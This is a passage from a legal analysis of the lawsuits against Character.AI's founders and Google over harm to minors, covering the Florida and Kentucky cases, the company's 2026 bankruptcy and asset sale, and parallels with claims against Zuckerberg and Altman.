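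Better evidence may have come from Google's app store. Insurance Journal, citing The Information, reported that Google warned Character Technologies in early 2024 that it might remove the app over concerns about teenagers' safety. If this is true, people at Google were concerned about teenagers' use of the app while Google Cloud was still a supplier. However, the source was a single unnamed former employee. Character Technologies also reportedly strengthened its filters in response, so Google could say it thought the problem was being fixed. The warning came either shortly before the death in February or after it. Judge Conway did not mention the warning.

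The judge's inference about Google's knowledge was generous to Garcia, as the rules for a motion to dismiss allow. At trial, Garcia would probably have needed documents or testimony showing that Google staff knew about defects in Character.AI itself. Garcia's July 2025 complaint added detail to the aiding and abetting claims, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025), but the case settled before a jury could consider them.

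### User data and Alphabet

Garcia also claimed that Google had unjustly enriched itself. Judge Conway narrowed this claim because Florida law requires the plaintiff to confer the benefit directly on the defendant. The judge found that Google's access to models trained on users' chats was too indirect a benefit, but that its alleged access to the user data itself, including Garcia's son's, could count as a direct one. The judge allowed that part of the claim to continue but warned that discovery might show the allegation to be untrue.

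Garcia's side said at the April 2025 hearing that she wanted to drop Alphabet, Google's parent company, from the case. Judge Conway dismissed the claims against Alphabet without prejudice, which left Garcia free to bring them again. Garcia did not include Alphabet in her July complaint, so the judge never decided whether Alphabet could be liable for Google's dealings with the founders.

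## Later suits: Texas, Kentucky and the claims against Sam Altman

Two families sued Character Technologies and its founders in Texas federal court in December 2024, seven weeks after Garcia filed in Florida. In *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, they alleged that the app had led minors to harm themselves. The founders said they had no ties to Texas, and the parents answered, much as Garcia did, that the two men were the company's alter egos. The case then went to arbitration, which is private and usually ends in a confidential ruling, so other plaintiffs learned almost nothing from it about the founders' liability.

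Three more families sued in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York. One case concerned the death of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, and the others concerned sexualised chats with minors. The founders appear to have been defendants in all three. The January 2026 settlement covered these cases and the Texas case, leaving Kentucky's suit as the main one against the founders.

### Kentucky sues the founders but not Google

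Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued in Franklin Circuit Court, a state court, on 8 January 2026, the day after the filing that announced Garcia's settlement. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes five claims against the company and both founders: unfair and deceptive practices, unfair use of children's data, breach of a state data protection law that had taken effect a week earlier, violation of privacy, and unjust enrichment. All five are based on Kentucky law, which helps keep the case out of federal court.

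A plaintiff has to prove less in a consumer protection suit than in a wrongful death suit. Coleman has to prove unfair or deceptive practices, whereas Garcia would have had to connect the founders to one boy's death. Coleman can seek up to $2,000 for each wilful violation.

Leaving Google out may help Coleman. Garcia had to argue both that Google thought the technology too risky to release and that Google helped the founders release it. Coleman can use Google's caution as evidence against the founders without having to argue that Google helped them.

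He alleges that Shazeer controlled product safety, interface design and data collection, raised the money for a national launch, and approved the release. The last allegation is the most useful because it concerns a decision that a witness or an email could confirm.

Coleman also alleges that each founder at least "had the authority to control" the company's practices, a stock phrase from cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In those cases, federal courts generally allow an injunction against an executive who took part in a deceptive practice or had authority to control it. They order the executive to pay money only if he also knew about the deception or was recklessly indifferent to it. If Kentucky's courts do the same, Coleman won't need to prove which parts of the model Shazeer wrote, since a chief executive plainly had authority over the app.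 To recover money from Shazeer, Coleman will also need to prove that he knew about the deception or was recklessly indifferent to it.

The alter ego allegations are much less detailed. Coleman alleges "a single enterprise with a unity of interest" but describes no mixing of money or neglect of corporate formalities. Shazeer's lawyers could answer with the board records and funding history they used in Florida.

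Coleman relies mainly on the founders' own conduct for jurisdiction too, whereas Garcia had conceded that it was not enough. The leading case is *Calder v. Jones* (1984), in which the Supreme Court let an actress sue a Florida reporter and his editor in California over an article about her, because they had aimed the article at California and knew she would suffer the harm there. The Court said that working for a newspaper did not protect the two men from being sued there, but that the newspaper's contacts with California did not count as theirs.

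Coleman echoes that case when he accuses Shazeer of conduct "expressly aimed at a nationwide market that includes Kentucky". But launching an app everywhere is almost the opposite of aiming it at Kentucky. Coleman has a better argument in the company's registration to do business in the state in August 2023, while both founders were running it. That still links only the company to Kentucky, so he would need to show that a founder was involved in the registration.

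### What the founders knew

Coleman's best evidence that the founders knew of the risk is probably the 2022 LaMDA paper, which lists De Freitas second and Shazeer fourth among about 60 authors. "LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" warns that people might talk to such a system without realising it is artificial, or might attribute a personality to it, and that someone could exploit this to deceive or manipulate them. The lawsuits are about roughly the same risk.

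Coleman puts more weight on the safety work that the paper left unfinished, but this argument is less convincing. The paper ends with plans to expand its safety objectives and collect far more labelled training data. Machine learning papers usually end with a list like this, and this one did not present its list as a set of conditions for releasing a product. The paper was also about Google's model, and Shazeer has sworn that he and his colleagues built a new one. Coleman offers very little evidence of what safety work the founders did or skipped at their own company before September 2022, which he would need to show that the launch was reckless.

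"Launch as fast as we can" is among the weaker quotations from Shazeer's interviews, since he does not mention skipping any tests in the passage that Coleman quotes.

Coleman also quotes a January 2023 podcast in which Shazeer supposedly called Character.AI "an experimental science", like chemistry "in the days of alchemy". The product's name is in square brackets, which means the state's lawyers inserted it, and Shazeer may have been talking about language models in general. He went on to say that the fun part was to "throw something out there" and let people use it however they wanted. This remark is more damaging to him because it is about releasing things to the public.

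On the same podcast, Shazeer said the product would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". Coleman lists this among the statements that allegedly misled the public about safety, and it is the only one by either founder. The others come from the company's website and from Karandeep Anand, its chief executive in 2025. The statement looks weak as a deceptive claim because it is a vague and hopeful prediction. It would be more useful as evidence of knowledge, because it shows that four months after the launch Shazeer expected vulnerable people to use the app.

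Coleman writes that Shazeer publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release". This is Coleman's most damaging quotation, but he cites no interview or other source for it. It goes well beyond the remark about products that "can say anything". If Shazeer never said it, the case that he knew of the danger is much weaker.

The complaint contains no public statement by De Freitas. To show what he knew, Coleman relies on Meena, an earlier chatbot that De Freitas helped develop at Google and that Google allegedly also refused to release on safety grounds. A second refusal would make it harder for De Freitas to say that he misunderstood the company's concerns. But in the paragraph about De Freitas, Coleman attributes the injuries to "Shazeer's personal decisions and directives". This is presumably a copying error, but it matters because Coleman has to connect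 each man to the harm separately.

Coleman filed an unredacted version of the complaint on 7 October 2026. It added alleged examples from 2025 of chatbots encouraging users to harm themselves, though Horwitz noted that it was unclear how the chats came about. Both founders had left by August 2024, so these examples are weak evidence against either man unless the state can trace them to a design choice made before he left.

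The new version adds nothing about the founders, because the paragraphs about them had no redactions. The state had blacked out material from the company's confidential documents, so its allegations against the two men probably came from public sources. Horwitz reported no response from either founder. The court had apparently not ruled by early December, since the court materials reviewed for Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) included no ruling.

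### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, five days after the unredacted complaint. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. The company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It was losing $8–9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

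Kentucky's October filing is unlikely to have caused the bankruptcy. The company had signed a transition services agreement with Disney by 18 September, according to a court notice it reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney then made the opening bid in the bankruptcy sale, offering $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims it owns.

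On 14 October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice reserving their right to challenge any sale (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Kentucky signed the notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states wanted any buyer to protect children and users' private chats. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule the states' objections to the sale rules, and the court approved the rules on 4 November (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

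Disney won its licence at the auction in December. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale. Character.AI replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive any accounts belonging to under-18s. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete them around the end of the month.

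The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which generally means that the buyer does not take on the seller's debts. People with claims against Character Technologies would have to share whatever money is left with its other creditors. The two winning bids total about $45 million in cash, and Kentucky's penalties alone could exceed that. The News International reported that minors hold over 2 million US accounts. If Kentucky's share of those accounts is close to its share of the US population, about 1.3 percent, and a court counted each account as a wilful violation, the penalties would be about $52 million. A court might count violations very differently, but Kentucky has a clear financial reason to pursue the founders. Garcia alleged that Shazeer alone received at least $750 million from the 2024 Google deal.

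### The automatic stay, indemnities and releases

The automatic stay halts most lawsuits against Character Technologies, but it does not normally protect the founders, who have not filed for bankruptcy. A court can extend the protection in unusual circumstances, typically where a judgment against someone else would in effect be a judgment against the bankrupt company. In 1986, a federal appeals court upheld a halt to suits against co-defendants of A.H. Robins, the maker of a harmful contraceptive device, partly because the company had to indemnify some of them. The founders could make a similar argument if Character Technologies promised to cover their losses, but it would be less persuasive because the company is selling its business, which leaves little reorganisation to protect.

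Kentucky is in a better position than a family would be, because the stay has an exception for governments enforcing laws that protect the public. Coleman can continue his case against the company, seek an injunction and ask the court to set a penalty, but he cannot collect the penalty outside the bankruptcy. An injunction against the company would achieve little once someone else owns the app.

Delaware law allows a company to indemnify its officers for legal costs and judgments if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed that they were not acting against its interests. The bankruptcy makes any promise to indemnify the founders worth much less, because they would have to claim the money alongside other creditors. Bankruptcy law also generally disallows a reimbursement claim by someone who shares the company's liability but hasn't yet paid.

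Insurance could matter more, because many companies buy policies that pay an executive directly when the company can't. These policies often exclude claims for bodily injury, so they may be more useful against Kentucky's deception claims than against a wrongful death suit. Insurers may also refuse to pay penalties for wilful conduct. The founders' insurance cover is not publicly known.

A release in the bankruptcy is also unlikely to protect the founders. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court refused to let a bankruptcy plan cancel opioid victims' claims against the Sackler family without the victims' consent. The Sacklers had owned Purdue but had not filed for bankruptcy themselves. By the same reasoning, Character Technologies' plan could not cancel a family's negligence claim against Shazeer personally without the family's consent.

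An alter ego claim is more vulnerable. If every creditor could make the same argument, that the owners dominated and misused the company, courts often treat the claim as the company's own property. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware took this view of a similar claim in *In re Emoral* (2014). The injured plaintiffs lost because the bankrupt company's trustee had already released the claim. Character Technologies could therefore, in principle, settle or sell an alter ego claim against its founders, after which individual families could no longer bring it. The proposed order for the Disney sale includes releases, but such releases usually protect the buyer and seller rather than former executives.

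### Zuckerberg and Altman

Showing that the founders personally took part in the wrongdoing may be Kentucky's safer route to their money, but the most discouraging precedent is a pair of rulings on Mark Zuckerberg. Families suing Meta in federal court in California over social media's effects on children also sued Zuckerberg, alleging that he knew about the dangers and helped to hide them. In April 2024, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument that his prominence gave him a personal duty to disclose what he knew. In November 2024, she dismissed the remaining claims against him because his control of the company was not enough to make him liable and the families had not alleged enough to show that he took part in the concealment or directed it.

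Zuckerberg lives in California, so the judge could decide whether he participated, a question the Florida court never reached. He also controls a majority of Meta's votes, more power than Shazeer seems to have had at Character Technologies. A plaintiff who relies only on the founders' authority would probably lose before the same judge. New Mexico's attorney general also named Zuckerberg at first in a state court suit against Meta under consumer protection law, but Zuckerberg did not remain a defendant.

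The ruling is less of a problem for Coleman's claim that the founders released an unsafe product. The families accused Zuckerberg of hiding risks, whereas Coleman alleges that Shazeer and De Freitas built much of the model themselves and chose to launch it. His deception claims are closer to the ones that failed, especially those against De Freitas, who made none of the statements Coleman quotes.

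The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine made a more specific accusation against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, when they sued in San Francisco in August 2025 over their son's death. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that Altman brought forward the launch of the GPT-4o model to get ahead of Google and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. Even if they prove this, they would still have to show that further testing would have found the problem and that OpenAI would have fixed it.

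Florida's attorney general also named Altman in a 2026 suit against OpenAI. Altman lives in California, so a Florida court would have to consider whether it has jurisdiction over him, as one did with the Character.AI founders. The Raines avoided that question by suing in California.

Coleman's closest parallel to the Raines' allegation is the decision to launch Character.AI on 16 September 2022, but he does not identify anyone at Character Technologies who asked the founders to wait.
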